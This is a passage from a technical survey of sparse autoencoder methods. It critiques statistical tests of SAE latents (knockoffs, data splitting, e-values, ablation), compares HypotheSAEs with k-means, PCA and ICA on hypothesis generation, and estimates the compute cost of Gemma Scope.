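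A shuffled copy of a column would be too weak a comparison, because even an irrelevant column can look more relevant than its shuffled copy. Suppose column 1 determines the outcome, and column 2 is irrelevant but has a correlation of 0.9 with column 1. Column 2 will then be correlated with the outcome, while a shuffled copy of it will not. The knockoff of column 2 has to keep the 0.9 correlation with column 1, so that it looks as relevant as column 2.

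More exactly, exchanging any set of columns with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of the table unchanged. The analyst also has to make the knockoffs without looking at the outcome, so they carry no information about it beyond what the real columns carry. If the columns follow a multivariate bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), it is enough to match the averages and the covariances:

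$$\mathrm{cov}(\tilde X_j,X_k)=\mathrm{cov}(X_j,X_k)\ \ (j\neq k),\qquad \mathrm{cov}(\tilde X_j,X_j)=\mathrm{var}(X_j)-s_j$$

Here $\tilde X_j$ is the knockoff of column $X_j$. The knockoffs also have the same covariances with each other as the real columns do. A larger $s_j$ makes a knockoff differ more from its original, so a relevant column is easier to tell from its knockoff, but the correlations in the table limit how large $s_j$ can be.

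The analyst then fits one model, such as a LASSO, to the real columns and the knockoffs together, and computes

$$W_j=|\beta_j|-|\tilde\beta_j|$$

where $\beta_j$ and $\tilde\beta_j$ are the weights on column $j$ and its knockoff. For an irrelevant column, the two are statistically interchangeable, so $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of columns with $W_j$ at or below $-t$ therefore gives an estimate of how many irrelevant columns have $W_j$ at or above $t$. Call this number $N_t^-$, and let $N_t^+$ be the number of columns, relevant or not, with $W_j$ at or above $t$. The knockoff+ rule finds the smallest positive $t$ that satisfies

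$$\frac{1+N_t^-}{N_t^+}\le q$$

and selects every column whose $W_j$ is at least that large.

If the knockoffs are constructed correctly, this keeps the FDR at or below $q$ for any sample size and any relation between the columns and the outcome. The weights don't have to come from a LASSO. *DeepPINK* (Lu, Fan and colleagues, 2018) uses a neural network. Each column and its knockoff feed into a shared unit through separate weights, so they compete for influence on the prediction. The comparison between them also uses the weights in later layers.

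### 129 latents out of 512

Enkhbayar applied knockoffs to SAE latents in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (November 2025). The task was to tell positive from negative film reviews, using 4,096 labelled sentences. The latents came from an existing SAE on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, a small open language model.

Estimating the covariances reliably requires more sentences than latents, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 latents with the highest average activation out of 32,768. Enkhbayar then generated Gaussian knockoffs and fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to the 512 latents and their 512 knockoffs. With a target false discovery rate of 10%, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 latents passed.

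With 129 latents selected, the rule allows at most 11 latents to score at or below −0.158, because (1 + 11)/129 is 0.093 and (1 + 12)/129 is 0.101, which is over the limit. So by the method's own estimate, at most about 11 of the 129 selected latents are irrelevant.

The FDR is the proportion of discoveries that are false, averaged over many repetitions of the whole study. A method that returned a completely false list one time in ten and a perfect list otherwise would have an FDR of 10%. Enkhbayar would let researchers report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives", but controlling the FDR at 10% doesn't guarantee this.

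The larger problem is that the guarantee requires knockoffs built from the true joint distribution of the latents, and Enkhbayar substitutes a Gaussian distribution with the same averages and nearly the same covariances. One of the selected latents is zero on 95% of the sentences and never negative, while its Gaussian knockoff is practically never zero and can be negative. The two are therefore not interchangeable, and an irrelevant latent no longer has to get a negative score half the time. Enkhbayar acknowledges the substitution in the abstract but later writes that the method makes no assumption of normality.

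We can't tell from this how much the FDR rises. Barber, Candès and Samworth (2018), in *Robust inference with knockoffs*, prove that it can rise in proportion to the errors in the estimated distribution, and they point to examples with heavy-tailed variables in which matching only averages and covariances fails to control the FDR. They note that their bounds describe the worst case. We could check directly by keeping the real latents, inventing labels that depend on a known few of them, and counting the false selections.

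Knockoffs suit SAE latents in one way, because the method requires a lot of knowledge about the variables but none about how they affect the outcome. A researcher can gain that knowledge by running a language model on as much unlabelled text as the budget allows. Barber and colleagues mention training a generative network to produce more realistic knockoffs, and this data would suit that method.

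### Noise, misleading latents and accuracy

Enkhbayar concludes that about 75% of the 512 latents carry no signal for the task. But a latent can miss the threshold just because its signal is weak, and the scores suggest that more than 25% are relevant. Of the 512 latents, 332 had a positive score and 180 scored zero or below. If the knockoffs are valid, irrelevant latents are positive about as often as they are negative, so at most about 180 of the positive ones are irrelevant. That leaves at least about 150 relevant latents, or 30% of the total, and there could be many more.

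Enkhbayar probably also missed some relevant latents because of the method used to generate the knockoffs. The method uses the same $s$ for every column and limits it to twice the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, which is close to zero when some columns nearly duplicate others. In a table whose columns all have variance 1, a single pair with a correlation of 0.99 would give every knockoff a correlation of at least 0.98 with its original. Candès and colleagues warn that this construction detects very little when there are many variables.

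Enkhbayar also describes the latents with the most negative scores (−0.297 to −0.445 for the bottom five) as "actively misleading". But irrelevant latents get negative scores as often as positive ones, and the threshold relies on this symmetry to estimate the number of false discoveries among the positive scores from the negative ones. A latent with a score of −0.4 may be one whose knockoff happened to get the larger weight, and another random draw of the knockoffs could reverse the sign.

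Enkhbayar compared selected and rejected latents on the same score used to select them, so the reported separation between the two groups is circular. Their average scores differ by 1.79 standard deviations. If all 512 scores were random draws from a bell curve, separating the top 129 from the rest would give a difference of about 2.7 by the same formula.

The classifier's 77.4% accuracy is no better as evidence, because Enkhbayar measured it on the training sentences. It is also unclear which inputs the classifier used. According to a figure caption, it used only the 129 selected latents, but according to the main text, it used all 512 latents plus their knockoffs. With 1,024 columns and 4,096 sentences, an unpenalized linear fit would get about 72% of random labels right. The L1 penalty would lower that figure, but testing on held-out sentences would have avoided the problem.

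The experiment used one dataset, one SAE and one random seed, so we don't know how much the list of 129 would change with new knockoffs or new sentences. Enkhbayar's first cut, which ranked latents by average activation, may also have removed good candidates. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports that a similar ranking, by how often latents are active, selects ones that are always on, and that the top token was "the" for every latent it returned as most interpretable. In Enkhbayar's experiment, seven of the ten highest-scoring latents are active on more than half the sentences. A latent for a rare but informative word such as "tedious" might never have entered the test.

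Choosing the 512 latents without looking at the labels preserves the guarantee but changes what "relevant" means. A latent now has to add information about the label beyond what the other 511 provide, and it may do so because it is correlated with a latent that the first cut removed. Testing the whole dictionary would avoid this, but Enkhbayar says that the computation grows with the square of the number of latents, so 64 times as many would take about 4,000 times the computation. It would also require far more than 4,096 sentences.

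### Splitting the data instead of copying the variables

*Provable FDR Control for Deep Feature Selection* (Sawaya, 2025; AISTATS 2026) controls the FDR without building knockoffs. Its guarantee covers a wide range of deep networks whose first layer connects every input to every unit.

The method splits the rows into two halves and trains a separate network on each. In each half, it adds up the gradient of the network's output with respect to variable $j$ over all rows, which gives two sensitivities, $\xi_{j1}$ and $\xi_{j2}$. It then computes a score such as

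$$M_j=\mathrm{sign}(\xi_{j1}\xi_{j2})\,\min(|\xi_{j1}|,|\xi_{j2}|)$$

For a relevant variable, the effect should have the same direction in both networks, which makes the score positive. For an irrelevant one, the directions match about half the time, so the number of negative scores again estimates the number of false discoveries.

This agreement by chance depends on the strong assumption that rotating the table in any way that leaves the relevant directions fixed does not change its distribution. Sawaya notes that this excludes discrete values and some kinds of correlation. It would also exclude SAE latents, which are exactly zero most of the time. The guarantee holds only in the limit of many variables, with a fixed share of them relevant. A dictionary in which 50 of 32,768 latents matter is far from meeting these conditions.

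Sawaya tested the method on 500 independent, normally distributed variables, half of them relevant, with a target FDR of 10%, and compared it with two earlier neural methods. DeepLINK trains an autoencoder on the data and uses it to generate knockoffs, while the Neural Gaussian Mirror adds noise to each variable and also subtracts it. Each cell in the results table gives two percentages, the FDR and then the share of relevant variables found.

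| Rows | Sawaya, plain network | Sawaya, recurrent network | DeepLINK | Neural Gaussian Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 7.5 / 83.0 | 10.1 / 100 | 8.9 / 99.9 | 8.6 / 85.1 |
| 1,000 | 6.0 / 18.6 | 7.2 / 63.7 | 6.5 / 46.7 | 13.1 / 65.8 |
| 500 | 8.7 / 3.1 | 4.7 / 4.0 | 1.9 / 0.3 | 24.2 / 38.0 |

With 500 rows, Sawaya's method and DeepLINK kept the false discovery rate (FDR) below 10% but found almost none of the relevant variables. The Neural Gaussian Mirror found many more, but its FDR exceeded 10%. Sawaya ran it with several shortcuts to save computation, which may have worsened its results.

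Adding up signed gradients can also miss relevant variables. If the outcome depends on the square of a variable centred on zero, the gradient is positive on one side of zero and negative on the other, and the sum is close to zero. The planted variables in the RING and XOR tables have the same symmetry, so this method would probably miss them.

### Survey answers with 12,005 latents

Carlson (2025), in *Making Interpretable Discoveries from Unstructured Data*, tests all the active latents in a dictionary at once, but limits a different kind of error. The method turns each text into a row of zeros and ones that record whether each latent is active on any token. For each latent, it then calculates the difference in means between two groups of texts and applies a carefully chosen cut-off.

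Carlson's method sets the cut-off by multiplying each text's deviation from the average by a random number, recalculating all the test statistics, and repeating this 10,000 times. This procedure preserves the correlations between latents and shows how large the statistics get by chance. For a chosen number $k$, the cut-off is the value that the $k$-th largest statistic exceeds in 5% of these rounds. The chance of making $k$ or more false discoveries is then at most about 5%.

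Carlson reanalysed a political experiment with 1,033 written answers. Participants saw a tweet by someone who opposed defunding the police, and in one version an article gave that person "social cover" for the opinion. They then explained in their own words why the person held it. Carlson used an existing SAE for Gemma 2 2B, in which 12,005 latents were active at least once. With $k=1$, which allows a 5% chance of any false discovery, two latents passed, both related to articles. With $k=5$, 11 passed, but this setting gives no protection against four false discoveries, which would be 36% of the list.

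The method doesn't need a Gaussian distribution for the latents, and it allows them to depend on one another in any way. It does need independent texts, and its guarantee holds only in the limit, as the following ratio goes to zero:

$$\frac{B^2\log^5(pn)}{n}$$

Here $p$ is the number of latents, $n$ is the number of texts, and $B$ is a constant above 1 that describes how extreme the data can be. With Carlson's numbers, the ratio is above 1,100. The cut-off may still be accurate, since such conditions are often stricter than necessary, but the theorem does not guarantee this for 1,033 answers.

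The analysis took a few minutes on one A100 GPU. The experimenters had assigned the tweets at random, so a real difference between the groups is an effect of the tweet.

### Whether the model uses the latent

As the steering experiments showed, a latent that tracks a concept may have little effect on what the model writes. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives an example from GPT-2 Small, on a standard task of working out which of two people receives something. A latent for cryptographic keys was associated with wrong answers, but ablating it (removing its contribution from the activation) didn't change the outcome. Raw activations predicted the failures about as well as latents did, with an AUC of 0.929, compared with 0.927 for the top 100 latents and 0.933 for all 24,576.

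Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that data on association, however plentiful, cannot in general show whether changing a variable would change the output. In a simple case, two coordinates always have equal values and the network uses only the second. The first predicts the output perfectly, but changing it has no effect on the output. For a real model, a researcher can get the missing information from the gradient of the output, which takes one backward pass through the model per prompt.

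They tested this on four language models by ablating latents that had passed a statistical test with a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. When an ablation had an effect, the gradient predicted its direction correctly in 91–97% of cases, while a linear probe did so in only 17–35%. The probe scored below chance partly because a prediction of zero counted as wrong. It read only the last token, and many of the latents were active only on earlier ones.

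Ablation experiments also need to control for multiple testing. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to ablations in 208 layers. Khera's poster at an ICML (2026) workshop on hypothesis testing, *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, uses e-values, which let a researcher look at the results after every prompt and stop at any point.

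An e-value is like the money left after starting with 1 and betting against the claim that a latent has no effect. *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* (2026) gives the formal condition that the e-value's expected value is at most 1 if the claim is true. In that case, the chance of reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. For example, suppose ablating a useless latent is as likely to raise the probability of the right answer as to lower it. If the researcher bets half the current money on "lower" each time, the money grows by half after a win and shrinks by half after a loss, so 15 wins in a row turn 1 into about 438.

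For many latents, the e-BH procedure takes the longest list of $k$ latents whose e-values are all at least

$$\frac{m}{\alpha k}$$

where $m$ is the number of candidates and $\alpha$ is the target FDR. This holds however the latents depend on one another, and nobody has to model their distribution. The bets do have to be fair, though. A researcher who picks candidates because they did well on certain prompts can't use the same prompts to test them.

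Khera tested 89 candidate latents in GPT-2 Small on the task of identifying the recipient. At a target false discovery rate of 5%, selecting six latents requires each to have an e-value of at least 297, and six did. Five of them already had published descriptions that fit the task. On artificial data with known answers, the method made no false discoveries in ten runs and was better at finding latents with larger effects than those with smaller ones.

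Gaussian knockoffs found nothing on the same GPT-2 data, but this may be only weak evidence against them. At a target false discovery rate of 5%, the knockoff+ rule can't return a nonempty list shorter than 20, because its estimate of that rate is at least 1 divided by the length of the list, even with no large negative scores. If Khera used that rule and only about six latents mattered, an empty list was the likely result. Knockoffs also test for association, rather than for an effect on the model as ablation does.

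Ablating one latent at a time can make a latent the model uses look unnecessary, because other parts of the model may do the same job. On the same GPT-2 task, *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) found latents that each made a measurable contribution, yet the model still got 98% of prompts right with fifteen of them ablated together. Ablation also requires at least one extra run of the model for every latent and prompt, whereas a test of association can use all the latents from a single run per prompt.

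This difference in computation suggests using the two tests in sequence. A researcher could shortlist latents by their association with an outcome on one set of texts, then ablate only the shortlist on a second set and apply e-BH to the results to limit false discoveries. The same statistical methods can also be applied to raw activations. Pythia-70M's activations have 512 coordinates, and Enkhbayar tested the same number of latents, so a knockoff test on the coordinates would have been a direct comparison that needed little computation.

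## Finding patterns nobody has named in advance

Suppose a researcher has thousands of headlines, knows how many clicks each one got, and wants to know what the popular ones have in common. Nobody has marked which headlines mention surprise or ask the reader a question. Without those labels, the researcher can't fit a probe or compute a difference of means for either pattern. A classifier trained on the clicks might predict them well, but its weights wouldn't give the researcher an explanation in words of why one headline gets more clicks than another.

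An SAE should be compared here with other methods that produce a list of candidate patterns. K-means clustering sorts texts into k groups, each around a central point. PCA finds the directions along which the data vary most, and independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose values are as statistically independent as possible. Topic models group texts by subject, and word counts treat every word or phrase as a candidate. A researcher can also show some of the texts to a language model and ask how the popular ones differ from the rest.

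### From a pile of texts to tested hypotheses

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes HypotheSAEs, a method that turns a collection of texts with a known outcome into a short list of hypotheses in plain English. In the paper, an OpenAI model converts each text into an embedding, a vector of 1,536 coordinates that summarizes the whole text. The researcher then trains a small TopK SAE on these embeddings. For speeches in the US Congress, the SAE had 4,096 latents, with at most 32 active on any one passage.

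Next, a LASSO predicts the outcome from the latents, with the penalty adjusted until exactly 20 latents have non-zero weights. The selection step is therefore a classical method from 1996. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) points out that any statistical model could replace the LASSO, and uses this flexibility to account for other properties of the texts. For example, a phrase might indicate a Democratic speaker in debates about defence and a Republican speaker in debates about health. A LASSO fitted to all the speeches together could miss the phrase because the two effects would cancel.

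A language model, GPT-4o, then generates three candidate descriptions of each selected latent. Each describes how ten texts that activate the latent strongly differ from ten that activate it weakly. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, applies each description to 100 strongly and 100 weakly activating texts, and the program keeps the description with the highest F1 score, which Movva and colleagues call its fidelity.

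Finally, GPT-4o-mini reads held-out texts and marks whether each description fits. A regression predicts the outcome from all 20 sets of marks, and a hypothesis counts as significant if its p-value is below 0.0025, the Bonferroni threshold for 20 tests. The correction covers only 20 tests because the search through thousands of latents used other texts, whereas Carlson's method must correct for every latent in the dictionary.

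Movva and colleagues prove that a predictive latent with an accurate description gives a predictive hypothesis. Let the outcome lie between 0 and 1. Let $S(Z)$ be the difference in its average between texts that activate the latent and texts that don't, and $S(\hat Z)$ the same difference for texts that do and don't fit the description. Then

$$|S(\hat Z)-S(Z)|\le\frac{1-\min(\text{recall},\text{precision})}{\min(\Pr[\hat Z=0],\Pr[Z=0])}$$

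Recall is how often the description fits when the latent is active, and precision is how often the latent is active when the description fits. Suppose the latent makes a difference of 0.4, recall is 0.8, precision is 0.9, and both the latent and the described concept are absent from 95% of texts. The description's difference can then be at most 0.21 smaller than the latent's, so it must be at least 0.19.

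The bound guarantees little for weaker effects. Most of the significant headline hypotheses made a difference of 0.09 to 0.16, and the average fidelity of 0.84 already allows an error of at least 0.16. The main reason to trust these hypotheses is therefore the held-out test.

### Headlines, restaurants and Congress

Movva and colleagues tried the method on three real questions: which of two headlines for the same article got more clicks on the website Upworthy, how many stars a Yelp review gave a restaurant, and which party a speaker in Congress belonged to in 2005–07. Each method proposed 20 hypotheses per question.

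They compared it with three other methods. BERTopic is a topic model that clusters embeddings. NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome and has a language model describe its units. HypoGeniC shows labelled examples to a language model and asks it for hypotheses. The table gives the number of significant hypotheses, and the time and cost for the speeches.

| Method | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Total (of 60) | Minutes | Cost |
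|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | 18 | $1.29 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 | 905 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 | 3 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 | 575 | $11.02 |

The 18 minutes include training the SAE on one A6000 graphics card, and the costs cover only OpenAI's charges. NLParam and HypoGeniC took so long because they have a language model check each hypothesis against every training text. When Movva and colleagues generated one description per latent and skipped the fidelity check, HypotheSAEs took 8 minutes and cost $0.15 on the speeches, and 14 of its 20 hypotheses were still significant. Training an SAE this small takes so little compute that it hardly affects the choice of method.

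BERTopic may have succeeded only once on the headlines because two headlines for the same article usually share a subject, so a method that gives each text one topic often can't tell them apart. On the reviews and speeches, HypotheSAEs led BERTopic by 30 to 22. The gap was also fairly small on three tests with planted topics, where HypotheSAEs had an average F1 of 0.57 and BERTopic 0.51.

Three researchers also rated the significant hypotheses about headlines and speeches. They found 23 of the 30 from HypotheSAEs both helpful and interpretable, compared with 7 in all from BERTopic. According to these hypotheses, headlines that mention surprise get more clicks and headlines that ask the reader a question get fewer.

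A significant hypothesis can still be uninteresting. For example, the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" was a marker of Republican speakers, probably because Republicans controlled both chambers at the time and handled much of the procedure. BERTopic found the same pattern.

Movva and colleagues tested HypotheSAEs against counts of 300 phrases that an earlier study had identified as partisan. The counts alone predicted the speaker's party with an AUC of 0.61. Adding the 33 significant hypotheses from a longer run of HypotheSAEs raised this to 0.74, and 28 of the 33 remained significant with the phrase counts included. A LASSO on all the words in the training speeches would have been a stronger baseline than a fixed list of phrases.

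### The same pipeline without an SAE

HypotheSAEs differs from its competitors in several ways, including how it names patterns, so its lead can't be attributed to the SAE alone. The ICML version of *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* adds a more direct test, which keeps the rest of the pipeline but replaces the SAE latents with raw embedding coordinates, principal components, or the 20 hidden units of a small network trained to predict the outcome. The second column averages AUC on two datasets with the share of variance explained on the third.

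| Candidate variables | Significant (of 60) | Predictiveness | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 45 | 0.717 | 0.836 |
| Raw coordinates | 30 | 0.706 | 0.545 |
| Hidden units | 27 | 0.699 | 0.640 |
| Principal components | 23 | 0.697 | 0.547 |

The SAE gives 15 more significant hypotheses than the raw coordinates, but together its hypotheses predict the outcome only slightly better. This fits the probing results, in which latents rarely improved prediction. The SAE mostly adds variables that a language model can describe accurately and that overlap less.

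The fidelity scores of the alternatives are very low. Half the texts in the fidelity check activate the variable strongly, so a description that fits every text would score 0.67. The descriptions of raw coordinates scored lower, yet half of them were significant predictors. A description such as "complains about rude staff" will predict a bad review however the language model came up with it. The baseline for the 45 significant hypotheses should therefore be about 30, not zero.

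The comparison may also have put the alternatives at a disadvantage. HypotheSAEs picks its example texts from those with positive values, which suits latents because they are never negative. A raw coordinate or principal component can also be negative, and its negative values may correspond to a different pattern. If the procedure was otherwise unchanged, the language model was never given examples of that pattern. The comparison also didn't include k-means with the same selection and naming steps, or a dictionary of random directions.

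### Three years of posts about ChatGPT

In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) studied what people posted about on Reddit's ChatGPT forum and how this changed between December 2022 and November 2025. They had no outcome to predict. They trained a TopK SAE with 128 latents, four of them active per post, on embeddings of 137,154 posts. A language model named the latents and then marked which posts fitted each name.

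The share of posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. The rise began around the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. Dai and colleagues calculate that a monitoring system based on these patterns could have detected the growth in emotional use by October 2024, several months before it was widely discussed in public.

They then checked whether k-means or PCA would have found the same patterns. They gave each method 128 patterns, counting the two ends of each principal component separately. They counted two patterns as a match if both were active on similar posts, with a degree of similarity that was rare in shuffled data.

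| Compared with the SAE | Matched one to one | SAE patterns split or merged | Found only by the SAE | Found only by the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 83 | 39 | 6 | 10 |
| PCA | 76 | 42 | 10 | 8 |

Of the 128 SAE patterns, 122 had some counterpart in the k-means list and 118 had one in the PCA list. The therapy pattern appeared in all three lists. Dai and colleagues conclude that their findings don't depend on the SAE. They used k-means and PCA with standard settings, so tuning might have brought the lists even closer.

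However, a match in this test is a fairly weak relation, because two patterns only have to overlap more than shuffled ones do. Where several patterns on each side overlapped, the procedure picked the best pairs and counted them as one-to-one matches. The comparison also lacks a second SAE trained from a different random start. If two SAEs matched each other on only 85 patterns, 83 matches with k-means would mean the methods are practically interchangeable, whereas 125 matches between the SAEs would mean the SAE was finding something more specific.

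The settings also made the SAE resemble a clustering method. A TopK SAE with one active latent per post would in effect assign each post to a single group, and using four active latents out of 128 is close to that. The dictionary was much too small for the SAE to make use of superposition.

### Shoppers and film viewers

The most detailed comparison with classical methods comes from Amazon and uses data on people's behaviour instead of text. In *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026) applied SAEs to user embeddings, the vectors that online services use to summarize what each customer buys or watches. They argue that each vector is roughly a weighted sum of a few patterns of behaviour, such as gardening and having a baby.

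A language model named the latents by comparing users who activated them with users who didn't. Given a request such as "pet owner", another model picked the relevant names, and the program ranked users by how strongly they activated those latents. Kozaczuk and colleagues put ICA, PCA and k-means through the same steps, setting each method's smallest values to zero until it was as sparse as the SAE. Another baseline compared the text of the request with the names of the product categories each user had bought from.

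They measured success by lift, which is the proportion of target people at the top of the ranking divided by their proportion in the whole population. Suppose 226 of 4,373 people are new parents, or 5.2%. A random group of 226 would contain about 12 of them, so if the top 226 in the ranking contain 58, the lift is about 5. Lift ignores everything below the cut-off, unlike AUC, which uses the whole ranking.

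The table gives results for 5,027 American shoppers. Six of the tasks were to predict later purchases in some category, and two were to find people who said they had become parents or moved house.

| Method | Lift, purchases | AUC, purchases | Lift, life events | AUC, life events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 1.93 | 0.705 | 5.30 | 0.715 |
| ICA | 1.86 | 0.695 | 4.75 | 0.713 |
| K-means | 1.85 | 0.680 | 4.29 | 0.676 |
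| Text of the request | 1.39 | 0.633 | 2.13 | 0.636 |

PCA was far behind, with a lift of 1.28 on purchases. The SAE had the highest lift in both sets of tasks, but ICA tied with it on AUC for life events. The SAE's other leads over ICA in the table are all statistically significant, though small for purchases.

The larger lead in lift for life events probably comes mainly from the task of identifying new parents. Since 21.5% of people had moved house, the lift for that task can't exceed 4.65 even with a perfect ranking, so an average of 5.30 means the lift for new parents was at least 5.95. The significance test compares five training runs of the SAE on these two tasks, so it provides little evidence of how the methods would do on other life events.

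The model used in the naming step also affected the results. When Kozaczuk and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B for one training run, the SAE's lead over ICA in lift for life events fell from 0.32 to about 0.03. Its lead over k-means in AUC for purchases fell from 0.031 to under 0.01.

On a second dataset, of 6,040 film viewers, the SAE's lift was clearly higher than that of ICA and PCA, but not k-means. With embeddings from one recommendation model, lift was 2.53 for the SAE and 2.16 for k-means. With embeddings from another, it was 2.38 and 2.41. Neither difference was significant. However, the SAE gave a score to about 98% of the relevant viewers, compared with 81–85% for k-means. Its latents were also less repetitive. For fans of the Jurassic Park films, k-means produced five versions of a taste for comedy, while the SAE produced five different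 themes, including science fiction.

Kozaczuk and colleagues also ran a test with known answers. They invented 75 habits and had a language model write shopping histories for 100,000 imaginary people. From the embeddings of a trained recommendation model, the SAE recovered the directions of 73 of the 75 habits (97%), compared with 59% for ICA, 52% for k-means and none for PCA. But the SAE often split a habit among several latents, so a single ICA component usually tracked a habit more closely than a single latent did. Each imaginary person had two to six habits, which is the kind of sparse mixture SAEs assume.

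### Why the verdicts differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers measured different things. Dai and colleagues tested whether two methods find overlapping patterns, and patterns can overlap even if one method's are much harder to describe. For example, a principal component that responds to posts about therapy and to posts about song lyrics could match the SAE's therapy latent, but a language model would struggle to name the component. PCA can therefore match most of an SAE's patterns on Reddit and still produce half as many significant hypotheses in the HypotheSAEs pipeline.

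The data and settings also differ. A Reddit post is usually about one or two things, so a single cluster can describe it reasonably well. A shopper's vector averages dozens of purchases, so a method that can add up many patterns should have more of an advantage. The shopping SAE had 512 latents for 128 coordinates, with about 23 active per person. This isn't the whole explanation, because the SAE had even more active latents on the film data and k-means still did about as well on lift.

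### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that SAEs are better for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones. Detection and steering start with a concept the researcher specifies, while hypothesis generation is meant to find one. A concept is "unknown" in this sense if the researcher couldn't have said beforehand that it would answer the question. Surprise, for example, is a familiar concept, but a researcher may not know that it draws readers to headlines.

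They give two reasons for the difference. First, an SAE's code contains less information than the activation, which is a handicap when a classifier could be trained on the activation directly, but a discovery task needs a list of precise candidates short enough to search. Second, errors matter less in discovery, because once a concept has a name, a language model can mark it in new texts and a statistician can test it without using the latent again, whereas a detector that relies on an unreliable latent has no such check.

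Researchers have used SAEs in this way to compare language models. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, a post from August 2025, treats latents as tags on each text and looks for tags more common in one model's answers than in another's. The fuller version, *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), reports that Grok 4 asked users for more context much more often than GPT-5 did. It also reports a difference few people would think to look for, that the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B produced more corrupted characters than a Qwen model.

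The HypotheSAEs comparison with and without an SAE is the best support for the argument, although Peng and Movva also led that work. The SAE latents produced more significant hypotheses than three other sets of candidates. But the argument mainly contrasts SAEs with probes and prompts, which can't produce a list of unknown concepts. K-means, PCA and ICA can, and the Reddit and film results show that they sometimes do about as well as SAEs.

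The shopping study also fits poorly into the division between known and unknown concepts. Somebody specifies "pet owner" in advance, so finding pet owners counts as acting on a known concept, yet the SAE did better there than its rivals. The task lacked labelled examples, so whether labels are available may predict an SAE's usefulness better than whether the concept is known. Peng and colleagues don't rule out that SAEs will become useful for known concepts.

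Testing hypotheses afterwards protects against false discoveries but not missed ones, because a concept without a latent never becomes a hypothesis. On the headlines, even the full set of latents predicted clicks with an AUC 0.08 lower than that of the original embeddings, so some information useful for predicting clicks was lost before the LASSO selected any latents.

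## What a suite of sparse autoencoders costs and what it buys

The SAEs used for hypothesis generation were small enough to train in minutes. Most of the probing and steering experiments used much larger ones from Gemma Scope, which was practical because Google DeepMind had already trained them and released them for free.

### Two suites from Google DeepMind

In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs at three places in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and at a few layers of the 27B model. The main release has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total, or more than 2,000 SAEs if we count the versions with different levels of sparsity. They trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens.

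According to DeepMind, Gemma Scope took over 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model from 2020. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so training it took roughly $3\times10^{23}$ arithmetic operations. Gemma Scope therefore took at least $6\times10^{22}$.

It also took about 20 pebibytes of disk space, nearly all of it for activations. Eight billion activations from one place in one layer of the 9B model fill about 100 tebibytes. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them with the language model. They needed each set repeatedly because they trained several SAEs on it.

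An SAE with 131,072 latents processed a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. Eight billion tokens make about two million batches, which would take the same setup roughly a day. FSNet averaged about 14 hours on tables.

Google DeepMind's announcement of the second suite, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), gives about 110 petabytes of stored data, five times as much as for the first, and over a trillion trained parameters. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues' *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) describes SAEs for five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion weights. Every layer has SAEs at three places, in two widths and at two levels of sparsity, which makes 12 per layer. The five models have 188 layers in total, so this comes to about 2,250 SAEs, plus as many again for the chat versions of the models. The count excludes the extra SAEs at four selected layers of each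 model and the transcoders, which are similar networks that predict a sublayer's output from its input.

### The arithmetic for one small SAE

Suppose we want a single SAE with 16,384 latents for Gemma 2 2B, which has about 2.6 billion weights and activations with 2,304 coordinates. The encoder and decoder have 37.7 million weights each, or 75.5 million together. Training a network takes about six operations per weight for each token, two to compute the output and four to work out how to adjust the weights. Over 4 billion tokens, that is

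$$6\times(75.5\times10^{6})\times(4\times10^{9})\approx1.8\times10^{18}$$

Running the language model takes about two operations per weight for each token:

$$2\times(2.6\times10^{9})\times(4\times10^{9})\approx2.1\times10^{19}$$

So producing the activations takes over ten times as much computation as training the SAE on them. Stopping the language model at the layer we want would save some of the computation spent on activations, about half for a middle layer.

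The total is $2.3\times10^{19}$ operations. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of their SAEs in 12 hours on one A100 GPU, at about $3\times10^{17}$ operations an hour. At that rate, this SAE would take about 75 hours.

A probe takes about $5.3\times10^{14}$ operations to run the model on 1,024 labelled prompts of 100 tokens each, and about $10^{9}$ more to fit a logistic regression to the results. The SAE takes over 40,000 times as much computation, mostly because it needs activations from 4 billion tokens rather than about 100,000.

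Once an SAE is trained, using it takes little compute. Encoding one token takes $7.5\times10^{7}$ operations, about 1.5% of what the language model uses for that token. This share grows with the number of latents and would be about 93% for a dictionary of a million.

### How many questions it takes to break even

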